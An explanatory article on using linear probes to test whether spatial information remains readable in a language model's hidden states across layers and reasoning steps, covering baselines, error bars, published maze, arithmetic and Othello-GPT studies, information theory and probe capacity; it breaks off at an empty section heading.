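# Using linear probes to test whether spatial information survives a model's reasoning steps

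## Linear probes and how they are run over reasoning steps

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they encode a particular fact in an easily readable form. For example, suppose a model answers questions about a picture of a mug and a book. Its activations may encode that the mug is to the left of the book. If a probe correctly predicts "left" or "right" from the activations for pictures outside its training set, the relation is readable at the point in the model where researchers took those activations.

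Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can train a separate probe at each step. Spatial tasks suit these studies because the position of an object in a scene or of a path in a maze has one right answer. Plotting the probes' scores in order gives a curve that seems to show when the model picks up a fact, how long it holds it, and when it loses it. Whether the curve actually shows this depends on how the models compute and on many choices the researchers make.

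### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model often used in probing work), and each layer updates the vector at every token position. The hidden state, which a probe takes as input, is the vector at one token position after one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

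In each layer, attention lets a position receive information from the hidden states at earlier positions, but not later ones. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives an image as a series of tokens, usually placed before the question. Attention works on these much as it does on any other tokens.

A model generates its reasoning one token at a time, computing new hidden states only for the newest token. The hidden states at earlier positions do not change, and the model can still attend to them. Two hundred words into its reasoning, it can therefore still draw directly on the image and the question. If a probe reads "left" late in the reasoning, the relation may have passed through the written steps, or the model may have retrieved it from the image tokens a moment earlier. In these studies, survival means only that a fact is still available at a later stage, regardless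 of how it got there.

Researchers use "stage" to mean different things. Some read one token after every layer, which follows a single pass of computation. Others read one layer at successive tokens of the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A few models also reason in latent steps, passing on a vector instead of a written word, so there is no text to inspect. Curves over layers and curves over written tokens can look alike, but they describe different processes. From one layer to the next, the model does one more round of processing on the same token, whereas from one written token to the next it runs through all its layers again with access to the whole context.

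### The probe itself

The method in its present form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers. Others had the idea at about the same time: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the field, traces it to two studies of 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The formula is short:

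p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, with d numbers in it. W is a table of weights with one row of d numbers for each possible label, and b holds one offset per label. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives each label a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. With only two labels, "left" and "right", the probe measures how far h lies along one direction in the space of hidden states and predicts "left" on one side of a cut-off and "right" on the other.

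Training adjusts W and b so that the correct label gets a high probability on the training examples, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the model's temperature in many places at once without disturbing it. They also noted that fitting a linear classifier of this kind is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. When the fact is a number, such as a coordinate, researchers use linear regression instead and usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

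The first well-known curve of probe scores comes from Alain and Bengio, who put probes after successive blocks of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet. Each probe was trained to predict the category, and the error fell almost steadily from 99 percent on the raw input to 31 percent after the last block. At least part of the reason is that the probes were trained to predict the same labels that the network had learned to output. ResNet-50 itself ends in a linear classifier, so training pushes its upper layers toward a form that a linear classifier can use.

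The last layers of a language model prepare the next word, so they need not keep "left of" in a form that a linear probe can read. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trains linear probes for relative positions, orientations and coordinates in several language models, and finds that the scores peak in the middle layers and drop sharply toward the end. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the best R² for spatial relations is 0.37, at layer 19. Even there, the probe leaves well over half of the variation unexplained, which the shape of the curve alone would not show.

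In their 2016 paper, Alain and Bengio ran probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training the network. Its random layers still reduced the probes' test error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A good score can therefore come from the input and the probe together, even if the model has learned nothing. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the model and the data used to train each. For this reason, a fact counts as linearly readable only if a linear probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on held-out examples.

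### From a fact to a curve

A probing study starts with a spatial fact that has an exact label for every example. Generated scenes make this easy, since the program that places the mug and the book also records which one is on the left. Photographs include borderline cases, such as a mug half in front of the book, where the probe's errors are hard to separate from disagreements among the people who labelled the pictures.

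The next step is to align the runs. Layers line up automatically, but written reasoning has to be aligned because a model may first mention the book at the twelfth token in one run and at the fortieth in another, so "token 30" has no common meaning. Researchers can force the reasoning into a fixed template, or they can read the hidden state at an event, such as the first mention of the second object or the last token before the answer. The risk with events is that some runs may lack them. If the model never mentions the book in a fifth of its runs and the researchers drop those runs at that stage, neighbouring points on the curve describe different sets of scenes.

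After fixing the stages, the researchers run the frozen model on every example and save the hidden states. They can let the model generate its own reasoning or give it a finished text. A supplied text gives perfect alignment, but the hidden states then come from processing steps the model didn't generate.

Training and test examples have to be split by scene. One picture often yields several questions ("Is the mug left of the book?", "Is the book right of the mug?"), and if these are divided between the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the picture. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), a study of seven multimodal models, avoids this by training a four-way probe for spatial relations on one set of scenes and testing it on a separate set. For other tasks, the split may have to be by something else, such as the layout of a maze or the sum in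 an arithmetic problem.

The researchers then train one probe per stage, using the same training scenes and the same penalty on large weights. They should set the penalty's strength without looking at the test scenes. Because each stage gets its own W, a flat curve means that each stage has a linear readout that works, but the one that works at the start may fail completely at the end.

A probe's score also needs to be compared with other scores. Belinkov asks, for example, whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. The simplest baseline is the score from always predicting the most common label. A stricter baseline is the score of the same probe trained on the same network with random weights, which shows how well the probe can do from the architecture and input alone. Some researchers add a control task with arbitrary labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. An upper limit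 is also useful, such as the score of a classifier trained to predict the same fact directly from the input.

Last comes the plot, with error bars. If a probe gets a share p of n independent test examples right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In this formula, n is the number of independent scenes, so a hundred pictures with three questions each do not count as three hundred examples.

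### An invented example: left or right

Suppose researchers generate 400 scenes with a mug and a book, half with the mug on the left. They show each scene to a vision-language model, ask which side the mug is on, and let the model reason in writing. They record one layer's activations at the end of the question, at the point where the reasoning has mentioned both objects, and at the last token before the answer. They train the probes on activations from 300 scenes and test them on the other 100. Always guessing the same side would give an accuracy of 0.50.

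| Stage | Probe accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.96 | 0.020 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Both objects named | 0.91 | 0.029 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.61 to 0.79 |

For the first row the sum is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100) = 0.0196, and the others follow in the same way.

The drop from 0.96 to 0.91 is a difference of five scenes, which is weak evidence of a decline. All three probes are tested on the same 100 scenes, so the right comparison counts the scenes on which two probes differ. The evidence for a decline is strongest if the probe at the end of the question gets five scenes right that the later probe gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. Even then, if the two probes were equally accurate, five differences would all fall in one direction by chance about 6 times in 100 (2 × ½⁵ = 0.0625). Any other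 pattern of overlap makes the evidence weaker.

The fall from 0.91 to 0.70 is at least three and a half standard errors, however much the two probes' errors overlap, so noise in the test set does not explain it. But 0.70 is also four standard errors above the 0.50 baseline, so by the definition given earlier, the spatial relation is still linearly readable just before the answer. The curve shows that a linear probe reads the relation much less well by that point, but it would be false to report that the model loses it.

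These error bars account only for the random choice of test scenes. Training on a different 300 scenes would give different probes, and the difference may not be small when each hidden state contains several thousand numbers. Repeating the procedure over several random splits shows how much the results vary. Using 1,000 test scenes instead of 100 would reduce the standard error at an accuracy of 0.91 from 0.029 to 0.009, so a five-point drop would be clear.

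More data of the same kind would leave the larger questions open, however:

- Could a more flexible probe still read the relation at the last token, where the linear one does badly?
- How much of the 0.96 comes from the hidden states, and how much from the probe's own ability to fit 300 examples?
- Do the labels go together with something easier, such as which object the question names first?
- Where the score stays high, did the relation come through the reasoning, or did the model look at the image again?
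- Where the score falls, has the model already written "left" in its reasoning, so that the last token has no need to carry it?
- Does the model's answer depend on what the probe reads?

### Masked coordinates in a maze

A published experiment on mazes shows how researchers can build the alignment into the text itself. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether drawing pictures in the middle of its reasoning helps BAGEL, an open model that produces images as well as text. It helped on several tasks, including paper folding and counting the cubes in a stack seen from a new side, but not on mazes. For the maze task, finding a path through a 5 × 5 grid from a red dot to a blue cross, the researchers fine-tuned BAGEL on worked solutions in different formats. Some solutions included drawings of the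 path so far, and others gave the coordinates of each point in words. In a further format, they replaced every coordinate in the reasoning with the same placeholder, called a mask token. This masked format did slightly better than the rest.

Wu and colleagues explained this by proposing that the model tracks its position internally without writing it down. To test the idea, they took the hidden state at each mask token after every layer and trained probes to predict the masked coordinate. They treated each coordinate as two five-way classifications, one for the column and one for the row, and averaged the two accuracies. They split the hidden states, which came from different chains of thought, 8:2 into training and validation sets.

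The masking gives every chain of thought comparable positions to probe, whatever the surrounding wording. It also removes the easiest way for a probe to succeed, which is to read back a written coordinate. Because the mask token is the same everywhere, its vector contains no information about the maze before the first round of attention, so any such information the probe finds there has come from other positions.

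Wu and colleagues ran the test on the same architecture with three sets of weights. With random weights, the probes did no better than guessing. With BAGEL's pretrained weights, before any training on mazes, accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then declined toward the last. With the weights from fine-tuning on the masked solutions, accuracy was close to perfect. The model never saw a coordinate at the masked points during that fine-tuning, so it must have learned to track position because doing so helped it write the rest of the solution. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines in the upper layers of the pretrained model because those layers specialise in predicting the next token. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports the same rise and fall for linear probes on text-only models, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to BAGEL or to mazes. However,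 part of the rise in the maze study follows from the design, because the mask token starts out empty.

The maze study's probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. Each had a hidden layer of 4,096 units, so it could pick up patterns that no single direction captures. The near-perfect score shows that position can be recovered from the hidden states, but a linear probe might well have scored lower. The same probes recovered nothing from an untrained network with random weights, so their flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the score.

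The surrounding text could still account for some of the probe's score. The worked solutions describe the route in words as well as coordinates, saying for example that the path goes right until it meets a wall, or that the edge of the maze blocks the way up. Anyone who reads those sentences next to the picture can work out most positions. Pretrained BAGEL solved none of the test mazes without further training, and it probably would not have produced the masked format unprompted, so its hidden states presumably come from solutions that the researchers supplied. Its curve shows only that the model can follow a described route, not that it can find one. A probe trained on the words alone would show how much of the score the description accounts for. Wu and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

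### A grid of probes over arithmetic

The maze study probes different layers at one kind of token. To see when a fact becomes readable, as well as at what depth, researchers also need to probe at successive positions in the text. The most thorough design of this sort comes from arithmetic and can be used for spatial tasks with little change. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model works out its answer before it begins to write its reasoning or while writing it.

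Their problems look like this: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ? Following three examples in the prompt, the model then writes a chain of thought in a fixed form: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Every problem of a given type has the same layout and differs only in its letters, digits and plus or minus signs. Each token position therefore has the same role in every problem, so no separate alignment step is needed. The models got nearly all the problems right.

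Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. The task of each probe was to name the value of its variable, a digit from 0 to 9. For a problem of the type shown, with about 50 positions, 28 layers and two variables, this comes to nearly 3,000 probes for one model. Each learned from 10,000 problems and faced 2,000 new ones. The result is a grid of accuracies with time along one side and depth along the other. To reduce the grid to a single moment for each variable v, they took the earliest position t at which the best layer l passes 90 percent:

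t*(v) = min { t : max over l of acc(t, l, v) > 0.9 }

They also recorded the best accuracy anywhere before the chain of thought begins, and the best anywhere from its first token on. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures include these:

| Variable | Best accuracy before the chain of thought | Best accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|
| B, stated outright (B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| B, one sum (B = 2 + 3) | 50.5% | 100% |
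| A, two sums (A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3) | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| C, one sum, not needed for the answer | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The value of B = 2 + 3 passes the 90 percent mark at token 16 of the chain of thought, before the model writes the digit 5 at token 17. So the probe is not reading back a digit that the model has already written. The masks in the maze study prevent this kind of reading back.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models do not have the answer when they finish reading the problem, and compute it step by step as they write. For A, the evidence is about as clear as probing gets. Probe accuracy for A before the chain of thought is 17.9 percent, and the proper baseline is closer to 18 percent than to the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten digits. Of the nine models they tested on this type of problem, five score exactly 17.8 percent for A, which is what one would expect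 from probes that have found nothing and pick the most common digit every time. A is therefore not readable before the reasoning starts.

The result for B is less clear. A probe that is right half the time, with a standard error of about one point, has found some information about B. Across the nine models, the best accuracy for B before the chain of thought ranges from 29 percent to 67 percent, and whether that counts as "not yet computed" depends on the threshold. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. When the examples in the prompt gave answers without written steps, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8 percent of the problems, and probes could read B with up to 69.1 percent accuracy before the model wrote anything. The model may compute more in advance when it can't write out the steps. Kudo and colleagues first released the study as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think*, and concluded then that models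 solve single-step sub-problems before the chain of thought begins. In the current version they conclude the opposite about the same kind of sum, and a partial score like the one for B is compatible with either conclusion.

That score depends heavily on how they split the data. Only 110 different additions and subtractions of two single digits have a non-negative, single-digit result. With a random split, each would appear about 90 times among 10,000 training problems, and a probe could do the arithmetic itself by learning that hidden states containing "2 + 3" go with the label 5. Kudo and colleagues kept every expression in the test set out of the training set, so a probe that scores above the baseline on B must rely on something shared by different expressions with the same result.

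The row for C is the most relevant to the spatial case. C is a distractor, a variable that the answer does not require, and the probes decode it better while the model is processing the problem than at any point in the reasoning. The hidden states over the equation for C have not changed, and every later token can still attend to them, so the drop is not forgetting, though it would look like it on a plot. The later positions do not carry C, and the chain of thought never needs it. Similarly, when a probe can no longer decode a mug's location halfway through a chain of thought, the location may still be available from earlier tokens but not needed at that step.

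## Information that is present and information a linear probe can read

In the invented mug-and-book study, probe accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.70 by the last token before the answer. The hidden state at that token may contain less information about where the mug is, or it may contain just as much in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate. Mutual information measures all the information the state contains about the mug's location, while usable information, a newer measure, includes only what a particular kind of classifier can extract. A linear probe estimates usable information.

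### Mutual information

The definition starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a label T:

H(T) = − Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible labels t. If the mug is on the left in half of the scenes, the entropy of "left or right" is 1 bit. Someone who sees the hidden state R will usually be less uncertain, and H(T | R) stands for the average uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is the difference:

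I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between the state and the label is 1 bit if the state determines which side the mug is on, and 0 if the state is unrelated to it. The definition allows any rule for getting from the state to the label, even one that would take a computer centuries to run.

Computation cannot add to mutual information. This is the data processing inequality, which holds for any function c:

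I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

In a transformer, the hidden states at all positions after one layer determine all the hidden states after the next. So the mutual information between the mug's side and the full set of states cannot rise from layer to layer.

Most probes read a single position, where no such rule applies because attention can bring in information from earlier positions, as it does at the mask tokens in the maze study. The new state may therefore contain much more information about the mug than the old one did.

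Each token a model writes adds to the full set of states, so the set's mutual information with the label cannot fall as long as the whole text fits in the model's context. By this measure, the model cannot lose information about the mug from one token to the next, even if the newest state contains less of it.

### Why the measure is too generous

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took mutual information to be what probing should estimate, and drew an awkward conclusion. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and assumed that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. In principle, then, one can work back from the states to the sentence. The data processing inequality now applies in both directions. The states cannot contain more about a label than the sentence, because BERT computes them from the sentence,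 and the sentence cannot contain more than the states, because it can be computed from them. The two amounts are equal:

I(T; sentence) = I(T; states)

BERT's states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and we know this before training a probe. Likewise, if a text describes where a mug and a book are, the model's states contain exactly as much information about their positions as the text does.

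Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later strengthened this point in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token alone in standard transformers with randomly initialized weights and ordinary training. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tried. For GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states at every position of one layer.

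So the last state identifies the whole prompt, and its mutual information with any fact that the prompt settles is at the maximum. In a text-only task, mutual information would stay at that maximum at every stage, whatever the model was doing. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that the information is still present when a probe fails. That inference is safe for text, but they leave open whether their result extends to vision models, so a late state may lack something that was in a picture. Their result also guarantees only that two states differ, not by how much. After the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states in their sample were 0.001 apart, and later layers may not be able to use such a small difference.

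Nor do probes measure mutual information well in practice. A probe's average loss on held-out examples gives a lower limit:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (probe's average loss)

The loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. A better probe brings the limit closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex. They used parts of speech in eleven languages as labels, and for each estimate they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's states determine the word, so they cannot contain less information than its fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, and call for a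 proper definition of how easy a fact is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just published one. Their definition begins with a set V of predictors that the reader may use. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the set can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](T)

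Here f[R](T) is the probability that f gives to the correct label after seeing R. Usable information is the improvement over the best predictor in V that sees nothing, written ∅:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, this is R² multiplied by the variance of the target.

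Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could break the code. For a reader without that power, the usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts the message. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to usable information.

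A linear probe fits this definition, with V as the set of all functions of the form softmax(Wh + b). Training searches V for the function with the lowest loss, and that function's loss on held-out examples estimates H_V(T | R). Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explained this connection in *Conditional probing* and used it to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argued that the purpose of probing was never to estimate mutual information. A model does useful work when it makes a property easier to read, much as decryption makes a message easier to read, and a restricted probe can detect that work.

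Usable information is measured in bits, and converting accuracy to bits can change the shape of a curve. Suppose each probe in the mug-and-book example has the same confidence on every scene, and that this confidence equals its accuracy. Accuracies of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.70 then correspond to 0.76, 0.56 and 0.12 bits. The five-scene drop between the first two stages, which was barely distinguishable from noise, is a loss of about a quarter of the usable information. At the last stage, accuracy is still above chance by over two fifths of the original margin, but less than a sixth of the usable information remains.

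### Two numbers and their product

A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h = (a, b), each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other. Let a be +1 when the object that the question names first is on the left, and let b be +1 when the question names the mug first. The label is the side the mug is on, +1 for left and −1 for right. It equals a times b:

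| a | b | a × b | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Mug named first and on the left |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Book named first and on the left, so the mug is on the right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Mug named first and on the right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Book named first and on the right, so the mug is on the left |

The state settles the label, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts "left" when the score is positive. To get all four cases right it would need

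- w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, for the two "left" cases;
- w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, for the two "right" cases.

Adding the first pair of conditions gives c > 0, and adding the second gives c < 0, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. The best linear boundary classifies three of the four cases correctly, but ordinary training does not find it. Neither a nor b correlates with the label over the four cases, so the gradient of the loss is zero when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero. The loss is convex, so this point is its minimum. The trained probe therefore gives "left" a probability of one half in every case, its accuracy is at chance, and the usable information is 0 bits.

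Now let a later layer write the product into the state, so that h = (a, b, ab). A probe that puts all its weight on the third number is always right, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit all along. The layer needs only two simple units to do this:

ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1

Probe accuracy would rise from 50 to 100 percent over these layers, even though they added no new information about the mug. If a still later layer erased the product but kept a and b, accuracy would fall back to 50 percent without any information being lost.

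In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran this experiment with the two numbers mixed into a 64-dimensional vector. Linear probes scored 50.1 percent, and probes that could also use products of pairs of the vector's entries scored 100 percent.

In real language models, linear probes can often read the XOR of two facts even when the facts are unrelated, a surprising finding discussed under the LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* XOR means "one or the other but not both", and is the product in another notation. One commenter suggests that models compute each fact slightly differently depending on the other. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a small but systematic difference is enough for a linear probe. If this is right, a probe can read a product that the model does not use. Another commenter tried to repeat the result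 with a name and the sentiment of a product review, and got above 90 percent accuracy for each fact but at most 75 percent for the XOR. That is weak support for the finding, since a linear probe can reach 75 percent using only the two separate facts, by getting three of the four cases right.

### Othello-GPT

Much the same thing happened by accident in a study of Othello, a game for two players on an 8 × 8 board in which each move turns over some of the opponent's pieces. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's only task was to predict the next move, and its top prediction was illegal just 0.01 percent of the time.

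To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. At the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.4 percent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

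In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each piece as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
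| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the new labels, rising from 90.8 percent after the first layer to 99.5 percent.

A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and whether that player is black. Let a be +1 if the piece belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be +1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The piece is black when ab = +1. Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe trained on all moves finds no consistent direction for colour. Nanda's earlier blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that a linear probe trained only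 on odd or only on even moves is nearly perfect, and that it works fairly well on the other moves if one reverses its answers. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had picked up a and b separately and multiplied them.

The size of the original error fits this explanation. A linear probe can read whether a square is empty because that depends linearly on the moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the remaining 47 percent would have an error rate of about 23.5 percent, which is between the two figures in the table's first row.

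In Othello-GPT, a single position also gains information through attention. Before the first attention step, the state at a position depends only on the latest move and its place in the game. From that state, Nanda and colleagues' linear probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 percent accuracy. The attention step brings in the earlier moves, and right after it the probe's accuracy was 98.9 percent.

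### Whether to use only linear probes

Results from Othello-GPT support both sides of the long dispute over linear and nonlinear probes. Nonlinear probes correctly showed that the model tracks the board, which researchers would have missed if they had relied on the earlier linear probes. But only a linear probe with the right labels showed how the model stores the board.

The main objection to flexible probes is that they may compute the answer themselves instead of reading it from the hidden state. In the extreme case Nanda describes, the probe is a powerful model that reads the list of moves from the hidden state and then works out the board. Since the last state identifies the whole prompt, such a probe could succeed on any text-based task, and its success would reveal nothing about the model. Small nonlinear probes are far less capable. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the states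 of an untrained Othello-GPT also identify the moves, yet the nonlinear probes still misjudged a quarter of the squares. But even a small probe can compute simple combinations itself, and one with two hidden units can multiply a and b as easily as the model can.

Another argument for linear probes is that a model's layers also access its state largely through linear operations. Every attention head and feed-forward block begins by multiplying the state by a weight matrix, so a fact that lies along one direction is immediately available. But feed-forward blocks also have nonlinear units, which can combine a and b even if no earlier layer has computed their product. A linear probe may therefore understate what the next layer can use.

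*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of models of atoms and molecules, subtracts from the hidden states everything that a linear function of a material's chemical composition can predict. It then uses what remains to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Linear regression gets an R² of about zero, while gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, get between 0.68 and 0.95. The subtraction removed only the linear part of the signal, and the trees correctly detected the rest. The study calls the trees' result inflation and recommends linear probes, because the trees rebuild a signal that the subtraction was meant to remove. Linear probes are better for checking whether the subtraction worked as designed, but testing whether the information is gone calls for a flexible method like the trees.

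Linear probes also have a practical advantage when samples are small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each, the size of the training set in the mug-and-book study. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neural-network probes scored lower than linear ones by a median of 0.015, and another common nonlinear method by a median of 0.068, mostly because their extra flexibility fitted noise. If a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one on a sample this small, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no nonlinearly encoded information.

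Linear and nonlinear probes often show similar trends across layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probes for direction and orientation as a described observer turns around. Nonlinear probes scored higher, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the scores of both kinds rose up to layer 20 and declined over the last eight layers. Belinkov mentions earlier studies that found the same, but adds that rankings can reverse under other measures, such as selectivity, which subtracts a probe's score on arbitrary labels from its score on the real ones.

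*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains linear and nonlinear probes on the positions of objects and would treat a large gap between their results as a sign of nonlinear encoding. A study of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS in a grid world reports a gap. Work on Othello-GPT showed that a gap can equally mean that the researchers chose labels that do not match the model's own. Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact of the matter about whether an encoding is linear. For example, if a unit in a physics model holds the square of a distance, the model encodes the squared distance linearly but not the distance itself.

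Lee and Kondor propose a middle course. They prove that if two models always give the same output scores, then, under mild conditions, a linear map plus a shift turns the final hidden states of one into those of the other. A good family of probes should not depend on which of the two models a researcher has. They show that, among families with a limited number of adjustable weights, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, which is enough for a and b. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the proof is exact only for the final layer, but most probing concerns the middle layers.

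Even at degree 2, a full probe on the 512 numbers in an Othello-GPT state has 131,841 weights per label, while a linear probe has 513. Lee and Kondor tested a smaller version on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which is again a product of two facts. They trained linear probes on each word, then combined the scores. In three small language models, a linear combination reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, a full degree-2 combination reached 0.82 to 0.87, and a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full degree-2 combination did worse than the single product because it overfitted.

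If the linear score for the mug and the book drops at a late stage but a small nonlinear probe still does well, researchers can try other labels at that stage, such as whether the object named first is on the left. A label that restores the linear score would suggest that the model has kept the relation in a different form. Researchers should choose the label on one set of scenes and test it on another, because if they try enough labels, one will do well by chance.

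## Probe capacity, control tasks and selectivity

Although a linear probe cannot multiply two numbers, it can memorise its training labels instead of detecting information the model has computed. This can happen because a probe often has several thousand adjustable weights and only a few hundred training examples. Probe capacity is the number of different labellings a probe can fit, whatever the model's states contain.

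### Counting the labellings

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out this number for linear classifiers in 1965. Take N hidden states of d numbers each, and label every one "left" or "right" in any way at all. There are 2^N ways to do this. A linear probe with an offset can reproduce C(N, d) of them without error, in the form that *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) uses:

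C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d

Here "N − 1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1.

The proof adds the states one at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Some of the existing labellings leave enough room to tilt the boundary to either side of the new state, so each of them turns into two. The rest fix the new state's label and stay single. A labelling leaves room if its boundary can pass exactly through the new state, and forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension. This gives the rule

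C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

For four states of two numbers each, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the states are the four combinations of a and b from the earlier example, the two missing labellings are the product ab and its reverse.

When N is no larger than d + 1, the sum includes every term and C(N, d) equals 2^N, so the probe can fit any labelling. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, it can fit all of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible labellings. If researchers tossed a coin to decide which scenes to call "left", some linear probe would still classify all 500 correctly. This holds for up to 4,097 examples, and even with 8,194 a linear probe can fit half of all labellings.

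Cover's count assumes that the states are in general position, with no special alignments such as three points on a line in a plane. Real hidden states may be less varied. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the number of dimensions the points span sets an upper limit on the count. If the 500 states spanned only 250 dimensions, counting the offset as one of them, a probe could fit at most half of the labellings. A penalty on large weights restricts the probe further, because the probe can then make little use of directions in which the states barely differ.

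In a typical probing study, a perfect score on the training examples isn't evidence that the model encodes spatial information, so only held-out scores count. If the labels were set by coin tosses, the probe could still fit the training examples perfectly, but it would do no better than chance on new scenes.

Held-out examples usually share some features with the training examples. A test sentence contains words that also occur in the training sentences, and a test scene may show a pair of objects that also appears in the training scenes. The probe can therefore score well on held-out examples by memorising a label for each word or pair.

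### Random labels for words

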